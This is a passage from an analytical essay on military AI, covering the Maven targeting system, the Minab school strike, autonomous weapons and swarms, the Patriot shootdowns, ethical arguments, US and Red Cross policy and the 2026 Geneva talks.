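An error rate of one in ten would be far lower than in the invented example, but it would still mean about 3,700 wrongly listed people. The true number may be higher, because the reported check was for links to Hamas, which governed Gaza as well as fighting from it. A clerk or a police officer could be correctly "linked" and still not be a lawful target.

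Correctly identifying a target does not by itself make a strike acceptable. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Israel had used AI to analyse phone calls and help locate Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander. The strikes that followed killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. Because the identification was correct, more accurate recognition would not have prevented the civilian deaths.

### Maven in the war with Iran

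The main American system is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. At Central Command, Maven drew on 179 sources of data in 2024, including drones, satellites and intercepted signals. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with yellow boxes. In the same program, the user selects a target, compares the aircraft or weapons that could strike it by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike, and watches the result. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

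*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials told reporters Maven had identified top-priority targets in Iran and helped to choose weapons. According to CSIS, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before and an average of about one every 86 seconds. Many people worked in parallel, and planners can prepare strikes on fixed sites long before a war, so people may have had longer than 86 seconds to decide on each target.

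The role of Anthropic's Claude is less clear. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One (2026) cautions against the idea of a "Claude-based" targeting system, because Claude is one component of the much larger Maven. Language models in Maven can answer analysts' questions, look for patterns across thousands of detections and propose courses of action. No public source establishes how many Iranian targets a language model proposed, rather than summarised or ranked after other software or people had found them.

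CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It argues that people can validate the AI's labels quickly and no longer waste time collecting data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software took over the gathering, the analysis could become more thorough.

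But CSIS also reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000. If the output was the same, human time per target fell to about 1% of what it had been. Cukor put analysis at 3% of the earlier time, so even if the 20 people did nothing else, each target would get only a third as much human analysis as before. His percentages were rough and described a different setting, and software can do some of the analysis too. Still, speed and staffing are not evidence of quality, and CSIS doesn't compare error rates.

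The few public figures on accuracy are old and discouraging. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Recognition software has probably improved since then. The figures also combine two different errors, missing a launcher and mistaking a school bus for one.

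### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American Tomahawk missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026), while early reports gave at least 175. About 120 of the dead were children. In March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) described a preliminary American finding that a "targeting error" had led to the strike, but the United States had still not officially accepted responsibility in September.

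The school stood beside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its walls. By 2016 a new wall separated the two, and satellite images from 2017 show a football pitch. Human Rights Watch (2026) found at least eight points of impact across the compound and the school in images taken after the attack. The damage at five of them was consistent with a weapon entering through the roof. This suggests that the attackers aimed at individual buildings, and that the school was not hit by a missile that missed a military target next door. The UN mission also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

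The error most likely came from an old record. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that the site had changed but the military had not updated its intelligence record. According to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note, and the military's systems did not exchange data with one another. On this account, those who approved the target lacked information that they should have had. CNN, however, reported in July that users had ignored warnings from intelligence systems that the information was out of date, which would be improper use.

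The role of AI is also in dispute. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed outdated data that people had failed to correct. Public information showed a school there, and satellite images showed the new walls and a separate entrance. But reviewers who did not compare old and new images "would have had little reason to doubt" that the area was military. Bloomberg, however, reported in September that Maven had recommended the site. Its sources listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with gaps in the information, cuts to civilian-protection staff, and a compressed timetable.

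David Petraeus, a retired American general, said on 23 October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by then, so it is unknown whether a model picked out the building or Maven only passed on an entry people had made years before. It is also unknown whether Claude had any part in the recommendation, and how long anyone looked at the target before approving it.

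Petraeus is probably right, but neither a human decision nor an old record would show whether the software was to blame. As with the false report about the Chinese ship, whoever approved the strike could have refused but may have seen no reason to. Lack of time is a weak excuse, because the building had been there for years and a reviewer could have asked for a new satellite image.

If the old-record explanation is correct, better image recognition would not necessarily have helped either. Software can correctly recognise a building, match it to its database entry and still propose a school as a target because the entry is outdated. Testing the recognition model alone would not find that fault. Testers would have to put outdated records into the whole system and see whether anyone noticed.

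### British plans

Britain wants faster targeting too. Its 2025 Strategic Defence Review announced a "digital targeting web", due in 2027, to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), written for Action on Armed Violence, a charity that monitors explosive weapons, criticises British plans over human control, civilian casualties and the Ministry of Defence's failure to record civilian harm. The last problem is the easiest to fix and probably the most urgent, because without those records the ministry cannot tell whether new software has made its strikes more or less harmful to civilians.

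In the British targeting process, Summers explains, a legal adviser considers whether the force could strike a target in compliance with international law, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. A label such as "valid target" leaves out the second judgement. A strike on a senior enemy commander in a crowded district may be lawful but still turn local people against the force or divide a coalition. No fixed rule determines whether the force should strike, and the answer depends on politics that sensors cannot detect.

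Summers thinks human oversight in its current form cannot work at machine speed. Summers proposes that allied governments agree now which judgements must remain human, and use the same technology to improve oversight. However, if the software nominates a hundred lawful targets an hour, the policy adviser will need either many more colleagues or the power to slow the software down.

### The case that targeting AI spares civilians

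Supporters of targeting AI can fairly point out that people make terrible mistakes without it. Crootof (2026) compares Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. A 2015 strike on a medical facility killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after a misidentification. Crootof holds the Pentagon, rather than AI, responsible for Minab. That judgement seems right, and it also means that a targeting system's error rate should be compared with that of real analysts, who get tired and have too much to read.

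Software could help reviewers by scanning footage that nobody has time to watch, comparing a site with older images, and checking each proposed target against a list of schools and hospitals. Some products, such as Athena AI, are meant to identify protected places as well as targets. The Minab strike supports the case for such tools, because a program that compared satellite images might have detected the new wall and the football pitch. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reported in September that Central Command had tightened its procedures after the strike and was using more AI to verify intelligence. An error rate that is acceptable for warnings may be too high for nominations, because a mistaken warning takes up some of a reviewer's time while a mistaken nomination can lead to deaths.

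The evidence that targeting AI has reduced civilian harm in practice is weak. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined Somalia, where American forces introduced Maven in December 2017. Civilian harm increased, and Shabibi found no evidence that the software had reduced it. Maven may not have caused the increase, because the United States had also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, which could have led to more deaths even without AI.

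Shabibi also describes a single strike in which the connection is closer. In 2019, while American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. The survivor, Barakat, said the passengers were three farm workers on their way home from an olive press. Two died, and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat a vehicle near a raid as a threat. Without the detection, there might have been no strike.

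Supporters often argue that AI makes each strike more precise, but the number of strikes also matters to civilians. Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes a day and one in 100 hits the wrong target. New software halves the error rate and, like Maven, allows ten times as many strikes. The force now hits five wrong targets a day instead of one. To keep the daily number at one, the software would have to cut the error rate by 90%. A supporter could answer that the extra strikes may end the war sooner, or that the force would have made them later anyway. Either may be true of a particular war, but showing it would take evidence about that war.

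Armed forces could test how the software affects analysts' errors without firing a weapon. They could give old target files, including some with known errors like the one at Minab, to two groups of trained analysts, one with the software and one without. Both groups would work at the pace of a real campaign. The armed forces would then count how many schools wrongly listed as targets each group approved, and how many genuine targets it rejected.

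## Weapons and swarms that act without a human decision

Someone presumably approved the strike on the school in Minab and could have refused. Once some weapons are running, nobody approves each strike or has the chance to refuse it, because the software itself picks the target or fires. On the FCAS list, the use case closest to such a weapon is threat assessment and aiming, followed by swarm flight control if the aircraft carry weapons.

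### From aiming to choosing

With automatic aiming, a person still chooses the target. A soldier using a rifle sight such as the Israeli SMASH marks a target and squeezes the trigger, and the sight releases the shot only when the bullet is likely to hit. As a result, fewer stray bullets hit bystanders. But mistakes also become deadlier, because if the soldier mistakes a farmer for a sniper, the shot is more likely to hit the farmer.

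Terminal guidance automates the last part of a drone's flight, as in the TAID Working Group's case of the operator who loses her video link. The pilot still chooses the target by marking an object on the screen. Over the next few seconds, the software follows that object from one video frame to the next and steers the drone towards it. The software tracks a patch of the picture without identifying what it shows, so it will follow a school bus as readily as a tank, and it may switch to the wrong vehicle if another passes in front.

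An autonomous weapon selects its own target. Its users give it an area, a time period and a target profile, which describes what to attack, such as a radar signal, the shape of a tank or the outline of a human body. They do not know which object it will attack or whether it will find one.

### Three weapons compared

All three weapons in the table below can kill by mistake, and no person confirms the shot at the moment of firing. On the American software scale they would all get index 1, the most critical grade. But most people would worry much more about the third weapon than the first.

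| | Ship's gun firing at incoming missiles | Drone that has lost its link | Loitering weapon seeking people in a town |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a person has chosen | When and where the gun may fire | One particular vehicle | An area, a period and a target profile |
| Last human decision before the attack | Minutes or hours earlier | Seconds earlier | Up to several hours earlier |
| Likely victims of a mistake | Aircrews and nearby ships | People near the vehicle or in another one | Anyone who lives there |
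| Can a person stop it? | Yes, but rarely in time for a particular shot | No | Only while a link works |
| Cost of holding fire | Possibly the ship and its crew | A missed target | A missed target |

The time since the last human decision is a poor guide to criticality. It is longer for the ship's gun than for the drone, yet the gun is usually the less serious case. Whether someone can still intervene is not a much better guide, since nobody can recall the drone but someone might be able to recall the loitering weapon.

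The number of people whom the weapon could mistake for a target matters more. Suppose that recognition software wrongly takes one civilian in 200 for a fighter, and that its errors are independent. If a weapon passes over *n* civilians without finding a fighter first, the chance that it attacks one of them is:

1 − (1 − 1/200)<sup>*n*</sup>

With the same software, this is 1% for two civilians near an isolated trench and 63% for 200 civilians in a town.

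The risk also depends on the kind of target. Soldiers, unlike missiles, can surrender or be too badly wounded to fight, and the law of armed conflict then forbids attacking them. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes that law, finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking it. The ICRC also distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, from civilian objects that soldiers are using temporarily. Civilian objects may return to civilian use before the weapon strikes, as when a bus that carried troops in the morning takes children home later that day.

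Finally, holding fire has worse consequences in some cases than in others. The whole crew may die if the ship's gun can't fire until a person decides, whereas if the loitering weapon doesn't attack, its users lose one weapon and can try again.

The third weapon is so critical because it hunts for human outlines in a street, not because it loiters. Israel's Harpy also circles over an area until it finds something to attack, but it dives at active radars, and over a desert it would be much less dangerous to civilians. The ship's gun, however, can be dangerous even at sea. In February 1991 the automatic gun on the American frigate Jarrett fired at radar decoys released by the battleship Missouri, and several rounds hit the Missouri.

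### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American system that defends an area on land against aircraft and missiles. Its task resembles that of the ship's gun, but during the 2003 invasion of Iraq it operated among many friendly aircraft, and it killed three allied airmen.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. A British Ministry of Defence inquiry, published in 2004, found that the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because its criteria for such missiles were very broad. The aircraft's identification signal was probably not working. The battery had no data link to its headquarters because some of its communications equipment had not arrived. Its crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to recognise standard threats, not false alarms,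 and they fired in what they believed was self-defence.

On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the software had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). Officers ordered the launchers to go from standby to ready, so that they could fire if necessary. But the system was in automatic mode and fired without a further order once the launchers were ready.

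The first crew decided to fire with too little information to decide well. In the second case, people took the decisive step without realising it. Both accidents happened even though trained soldiers were at the controls and could have prevented them.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot missile defence system's procedures were largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust its software. This suited the heavy missile attacks that engineers had designed it for. But in Iraq, Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each missile. If every sortie had passed one battery and the software had mistaken one aircraft in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms, compared with nine real missiles. Even a good missile defence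 system can therefore endanger friendly aircraft when they far outnumber enemy missiles, just as a low error rate can put many civilians on a target list. The task force wanted operators to have more control.

### Armed swarms

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so that one person can direct the group without flying each drone. The FCAS engineers listed swarms under flight control. Software that only keeps the drones from colliding is mostly harmless, but it becomes much more critical when it also decides which drone attacks which target.

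In an early example reported by the Wall Street Journal in September 2025, Ukrainian soldiers had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 attacks, typically with one reconnaissance drone and two that carried bombs. The soldiers chose the target area, and the drones worked out their routes and when each would drop its bombs. Three people could do a job that would otherwise take nine. Since people chose what to attack, these swarms were closer to automatic aiming than to autonomous weapons.

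Larger swarms make that division of work harder to maintain. If 20 drones each need one decision a minute, a single operator has three seconds for each decision. The operator could instead approve one plan for the whole group, but the plan must then cover what the drones do if events don't go as expected. For example, if the first drone destroys the target, the other 19 could return, wait or look for another target to attack. Only the last option turns the swarm into an autonomous weapon, and an operator who approved "the attack" might not know that the software included that option.

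One drone's error can also spread to the rest of a swarm. Suppose 20 drones each attack one vehicle, and the recognition software is wrong 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, on average one drone will attack the wrong vehicle, and it is practically impossible that all 20 will. But if one drone identifies a convoy and passes the label to the rest, there is a 95% chance of no wrong attacks and a 5% chance of 20. The average is the same, but the second swarm is more critical because a single error could destroy a whole column of refugees. Testing each drone separately would not reveal this difference.

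### Autonomous attacks in Ukraine

Terminal guidance is common in Ukraine because jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS estimated in 2025 that this guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, which would mean a force needs one or two drones per hit instead of about seven. Her estimate rests largely on interviews with people who build or use the drones, and it does not measure how often the pilot had chosen the right target.

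There is much less evidence for drones that choose their own targets. In October 2023 the Ukrainian company behind the Saker Scout told New Scientist that its drone had attacked without human oversight on a small scale. In June 2026 a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told the same magazine that fully autonomous drones had first killed soldiers two years earlier. Ten drones reportedly attacked an area, killed "a couple" of Russian soldiers and targeted a tank. A Ukrainian drone-maker said of the weapon, "Everything it sees will be killed." Later in 2026 there were allegations that a fully autonomous Russian weapon had killed three people in Ukraine.

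Nobody has publicly proved any of these accounts. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to exaggerate what their drones can do, and governments have a reason to accuse an enemy. The drone-maker also said that the weapon had no connection to its users and sent back no video. If so, the people who launched it would need some other source, such as a second drone, to learn whom it had killed. Video of a strike would not show whether the drone picked its own target, because the strike can look exactly the same if a pilot marked the target before losing the link.

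As of May 2026, humans remained in control of drone operations in Ukraine, according to Al Jazeera and others. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported in November that, according to activists, some forces had deployed armed drones that can strike targets independently, but had done so in only a few instances. The activists' claim seems reasonable, although deploying such a drone does not prove that it has ever chosen a target itself. The technical barrier is low, because a drone that can already recognise and follow vehicles only has to be allowed to attack one that nobody has marked.

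### Is missing human control wrong in itself?

The argument so far is that missing human control matters because it can cause harm. On that view, a better weapon would be less critical, and a perfect one might need no human control at all. Some philosophers and lawyers think this view leaves out something important, while others think human control is itself the danger.

**The responsibility gap.** The philosopher Robert Sparrow made this argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). In outline:

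1. Nobody may use a weapon in war unless someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for a truly autonomous weapon, because it makes choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander cannot, because the order to deploy the weapon did not determine whom it would attack.
4. The machine cannot, because it cannot suffer, so punishing it makes no sense.
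5. Therefore nobody can answer for these deaths, and nobody may use the weapon.

The main objection is to the third step. A commander who knowingly releases an unpredictable weapon takes a risk with other people's lives and can be held responsible for taking it, much as drunk drivers are held responsible for crashes they could no longer avoid. Sparrow anticipated this objection. He accepted that commanders are responsible when artillery goes astray, but thought it increasingly unfair to blame them as weapons make more of their own choices. It would be unfair to blame a commander who had no choice about using the weapon, or whom its makers had misled. But a commander who knew the risk and was free not to use the weapon has little ground to object to being blamed.

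In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller objected to the first step. Engineers build bridges to a reasonable standard of safety, and when a properly built bridge fails in a freak storm, nobody may be to blame. They argued that weapons can be built to such a standard too. The Minab strike, which a human probably approved, also shows that responsibility can disappear without an autonomous weapon.

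**Dignity.** Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that only a human can make the considered judgement that taking a life requires. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised a similar concern in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. Their views differ in detail, but the core of the argument is:

1. Deliberately killing a person is compatible with that person's dignity only if someone who understands what a human life is has considered whether to take it.
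2. A machine can sort people into categories, but does not understand what it is taking from them and cannot decide to show mercy.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects a person, no human has considered whether to kill that person.
4. Therefore the killing violates the victim's dignity, even if the victim was a lawful target.

Critics usually reply that the first step would condemn much of ordinary war. An artillery crew that shells a trench does not know who is in it and considers nobody's death individually. If that is acceptable, it is hard to see why an autonomous weapon is worse, since its commander has also considered the attack in general terms. A defender could answer that shelling strangers violates their dignity too, but this makes the argument much more radical. A more promising answer is that a weapon which picks out one person is different from a shell that lands on a position.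 However, that also covers a sniper who shoots at a uniform without a moment's thought, so the defender would need to explain why the mere possibility of mercy matters so much.

**Better compliance with the law.** Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, defended the opposite conclusion in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009):

1. Armed forces ought to use the means of fighting that will lead to the fewest violations of the law.
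2. Soldiers break the law partly because they are frightened, angry, exhausted or bent on revenge.
3. Machines have no such emotions. They also do not need to protect themselves, so they can wait until they are sure.
4. With good enough sensors and software, machines could therefore follow the law better than soldiers do.
5. If they did, armed forces ought to use them.

As evidence for the second step, Arkin cited a US Army survey from Iraq, published in 2006, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that all civilians deserved dignity and respect. He proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would check each planned attack against coded rules and block any that broke one. Such checks are plausible for rules that set fixed distances but much less so for proportionality. The same applies to Wolfgang Koch's claim that algorithms can already check legality.

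The fourth step is the weak one, partly because nobody has shown that such a machine exists. Arkin compared robots with frightened soldiers on the ground, but an officer who controls an unarmed scout or an armed drone from a distance is in no danger either. Much of the advantage comes from removing people from the battlefield, which does not require removing them from the decision. A machine that feels no anger also has no conscience. Some soldiers will refuse a government's order to commit a massacre, but an autonomous weapon will follow whatever target profile it receives unless someone has built in a limit that the government can't remove.

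### If the weapon never erred

If a weapon attacked only lawful targets, and only when the expected civilian harm was not excessive, the responsibility gap would do little to make it ethically critical. The weapon would cause no wrongful deaths, and its commander could fairly answer for the lawful ones because its behaviour would be reliable. Arkin's argument would be at its strongest, since using anything else would mean accepting more violations.

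A perfect weapon would leave only the dignity argument unaffected, because that argument doesn't depend on the weapon making mistakes. It would apply to the loitering weapon that hunts people, but not to the ship's gun, which shoots at missiles, and hardly to the drone, whose target a person had chosen. If the argument is sound, a lack of human control is wrong in itself whenever a machine selects people to kill. But this wrong would have to be very serious to outweigh saving many lives. If soldiers killed ten civilians whom the perfect weapon would have spared, it would be hard to justify using soldiers to the civilians' families on the grounds of the enemy's dignity.

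"Never errs" can also mean, more weakly, that the weapon always finds exactly the people its user describes. Such a weapon would be extremely critical on any view, since the user might describe the members of an ethnic group or everyone at a protest. Its ethical criticality would come from improper use, which better recognition would make worse.

### The American directive

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires engineers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not fix those levels, and the US government says they can differ between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding how, when and where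 to use the weapon, without controlling each shot.

The directive uses the common definition of an autonomous weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Both kinds must pass tests in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. They must also stay within the time and area that the commander intended. If they cannot, they must break off or get instructions from an operator. If the software changes, for example through machine learning, testers must evaluate the weapon again.

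Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The three cases fare differently here:

- **The ship's gun** needs no such approval, because the directive exempts supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden attacks by objects such as missiles.
- **The drone** counts as semi-autonomous and is also exempt, provided that it has no mode in which it selects targets itself. The 2012 version expressly required that an uncrewed system which lost its link must not go on to attack a target that nobody had selected.
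- **The loitering weapon** needs approval at both stages, but the directive does not forbid it.

This ordering fits the differences in criticality well. But the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", which is when mistakes are most likely. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver. Mark Gubrud argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2015 that the semi-autonomous category was too broad, because if an operator may select a "group" of targets, a drone could hunt for its members by itself and still avoid the review. The directive also leaves out mines and cyber weapons, and apparently decision-support software, so a system that nominates a thousand targets a day may face less scrutiny under it than a single armed robot.

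### The Red Cross position

The Red Cross set out its proposals in May 2021, in a position that called for new legal rules and said common policy standards could complement them (ICRC (2021) dates it to 12 May). It doesn't want to ban all autonomous weapons, as an advocacy paper from the ICRC (2026) explains, but to stop the use of the least acceptable ones and regulate the others. A longer position paper from the ICRC (2026) proposes two bans:

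- a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain
- a ban on autonomous weapons that people design or use to target humans directly.

For all other autonomous weapons, the organisation wants limits on the types of target and on how long and over how large an area they operate. It would allow their use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and only if people supervise the weapons and can deactivate them in time.

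The loitering weapon in the town would break both the ban on targeting people and the rule about civilians. The ship's gun would usually be allowed in open water, though perhaps not near a busy port. The drone may not count as an autonomous weapon, because a person selected its target. If it does, an armoured troop carrier would be an acceptable type of target, but nobody could deactivate the drone after the link failed. It would presumably need a way to destroy or disarm itself if it lost track of the vehicle, which the position paper mentions as an option where necessary.

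In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC based part of its case for banning autonomous weapons that target people on risks beyond the battlefield. Police or border guards might acquire these weapons, although human rights law allows them to use lethal force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might copy or modify the weapons. These arguments concern improper use, so they would still hold if the weapons were extremely accurate.

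The ban would also forbid some fairly safe uses. A gun that fired only at people inside a fenced minefield on a closed border might endanger few civilians. But it could not easily recognise a soldier trying to surrender or defect, and once factories were producing such guns, nothing would stop their use elsewhere. A simple ban is also easier to check than a rule that depends on how many civilians were nearby.

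### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 member states. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In early September 2026 their expert group agreed on a text that defined lethal autonomous weapons. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described this as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

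The text covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target with force without intervention by a human operating the system. It calls for human judgement and control, but lets people exercise control indirectly and through measures taken beforehand. This sensibly allows for the frigate commander, but it might also allow someone to send a loitering weapon into a town with a time limit and a target profile. The ICRC had asked for a ban on targeting people and for targets to be limited to objects that are military by nature, but the draft it saw in August included neither. Austria complained after the meeting that a few delegations had secured important deletions at the last minute.

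A week later, diplomats set out what they wanted next at a preparatory meeting, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, gives Israel's position and those of Britain and France on a joint call for negotiations.

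| State | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia | Saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control |
| United States | Wanted several more years of expert work on how existing law applies, and voluntary exchanges about national practice |
| Israel | Opposed a timetable for a binding instrument |
| China | Supported further rules within the convention, under a mandate acceptable to everyone |
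| India | Wanted more structured discussion and no obstacles to legitimate research |
| Britain | Wanted a new mandate with broad support, but did not join the call for negotiations |
| France | Joined the call by 50 states for negotiations, but was willing to compromise |
| Austria and South Africa | Wanted a mandate to negotiate |

Germany also joined the call, so both founding partners of FCAS favoured negotiating rules. According to a separate United Nations transcript, Turkey accepted the September text on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations.

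The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. By the middle of the week a clear majority of members supported binding rules, according to a count by the campaign Stop Killer Robots (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the United States and Russia objected to much of the wording. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) described how states weakened the mandate in the last hours. A proposal to negotiate a "protocol", a binding addition to the convention, became one to negotiate an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the draft still promised to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, Russia's objections had led to the removal of both phrases, and states had agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead.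 Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the conference president, Julien Thoni, confirmed to AFP that some countries had rejected the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

States therefore have two years to draw up a text whose legal force is still undecided. Thoni expects the text to establish which weapons existing law forbids and which it allows under regulation. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepted that it also had shortcomings, ABC News reported. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

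The gloomier view seems closer to the truth. States took years to agree on what these weapons are, and that agreement is useful. But Russia and the United States can each still veto anything binding, and neither has shown much sign of wanting it. Løvold wants supporters of a treaty to negotiate one outside the CCW, as willing states did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. South Africa and South Korea warned in September against splitting the talks this way, because a treaty would achieve less without the major military powers. Such a treaty could still bind its members, including any European countries that build combat drones together, and it could ban targeting people, which the September text does not.

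## Mission planning, situational awareness and advice in a crisis

Software for mission planning and situational awareness assembles a picture of the battlefield and proposes what to do, but it does not release weapons. Similar tools can advise governments in a crisis. Azzano and colleagues placed both mission planning and situational awareness among the uses that might become critical, although Wolfgang Koch thought that observing and orienting were perhaps less so. The main reason to agree with Azzano and colleagues is that even if humans make every decision, a false picture can lead them to order an attack or start a war.

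### From many reports to one picture

A situational-awareness system receives reports from radars, cameras, radio intercepts and people, and turns them into a single map. It usually does so in four steps:

1. It converts all the reports to the same time and coordinates.
2. It works out which reports concern the same object.
3. It combines those reports into one position, one label and one level of confidence.
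4. It sends the result to people's screens and to other software, such as a mission planner.

A mistake in the second step can make one launcher look like two, or two look like one. A mistake in the third can make weak evidence look strong.

In a hypothetical case, a drone reports a launcher. Such reports are right 70% of the time, and before the report the object was equally likely to be a launcher or a construction vehicle. An analyst copies the report into a database, and an allied headquarters copies the database entry into its daily summary. The system now has three reports of a launcher in the same place, all from the same drone report.

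If the software treats three reports from one look by one drone as independent, it multiplies their odds. One report gives odds of 7 to 3, which is a probability of 70%. Multiplying the odds of all three gives (7/3)<sup>3</sup>, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. The correct figure is still 70%, because the second and third reports add no new evidence.

Engineers can prevent this by labelling every report with its original source and counting each source once. That is harder when a report comes through an ally's secret system, or when a language model condenses ten reports into a paragraph and leaves out their sources.

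### How a planner ranks the options

A mission planner generates several courses of action, estimates their outcomes, and ranks them by score. Suppose the options are to attack the suspected launcher now or to wait for a second drone to look. Someone has set the penalty at 10 points for hitting a construction vehicle and 2 points for leaving a real launcher alone during the wait. If *p* is the probability that the object is a launcher, the expected penalty is 10(1 − *p*) for attacking and 2*p* for waiting.

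| Probability of a launcher | Cost of attacking now | Cost of waiting | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (one report) | 3.0 | 1.4 | Wait |
| 93% (the same report counted three times) | 0.7 | 1.9 | Attack now |

The double counting has reversed the recommendation, so the commander sees "attack now" at the top of the list by a clear margin. Checking the planner's calculation would not reveal the problem, because the calculation is correct. To find it, someone would have to trace the 93% back to the drone.

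The penalty points are also value judgements. If someone had entered 4 points instead of 10 for hitting a construction vehicle, the planner would have recommended an attack even at 70%. A commander who doesn't know these numbers adopts someone else's view of how much risk to civilians is acceptable.

### Replacing the staff officers

In a traditional headquarters, staff officers do much of this work. *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, a British training case developed with the defence laboratory Dstl, describes a hypothetical AI system that would take over from several of them. It would process all incoming data and recommend tactical and strategic decisions to the commander. The expected benefits are faster and more accurate decisions, and a smaller forward headquarters that needs less protection and fewer supplies.

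In the worst case that the assessors consider, a commander short of time launches a strike on the system's recommendation. The data about civilian movements are wrong, so the strike kills far too many people and also fails to achieve its military purpose. The proposed safeguards include:

- displaying uncertainties, ethical concerns and the reasons for each recommendation
- requiring extra validation before the system recommends an air strike
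- offering alternative courses of action, with their risks in numbers
- putting a human in the loop for every decision with a high risk to civilians
- having independent assessors monitor the system, and auditing it continuously in realistic scenarios.

The developers would answer for the system's accuracy, and the armed forces for training and guidelines. Commanders would remain ultimately accountable for their actions.

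These measures are sensible, but they don't address the loss of the staff officers, who were themselves a safeguard. Suppose each of four people in a headquarters has a 30% chance of noticing that the civilian data are out of date. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or 76%, compared with 30% for a commander alone. The difference in practice is probably smaller, because colleagues influence one another and automation bias affects teams too. Even so, a force that counts the saved posts as a benefit should also account for the checks it loses.

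Displaying uncertainty also has a limit, because the system can only warn about gaps it can detect. If a village filled with refugees overnight and no sensor recorded it, yesterday's figures may still look reliable. Showing the age of each figure would help, as would the recommended pause for thought, although the pause would use up some of the time the system is supposed to save.

### Why indirect harm can be larger

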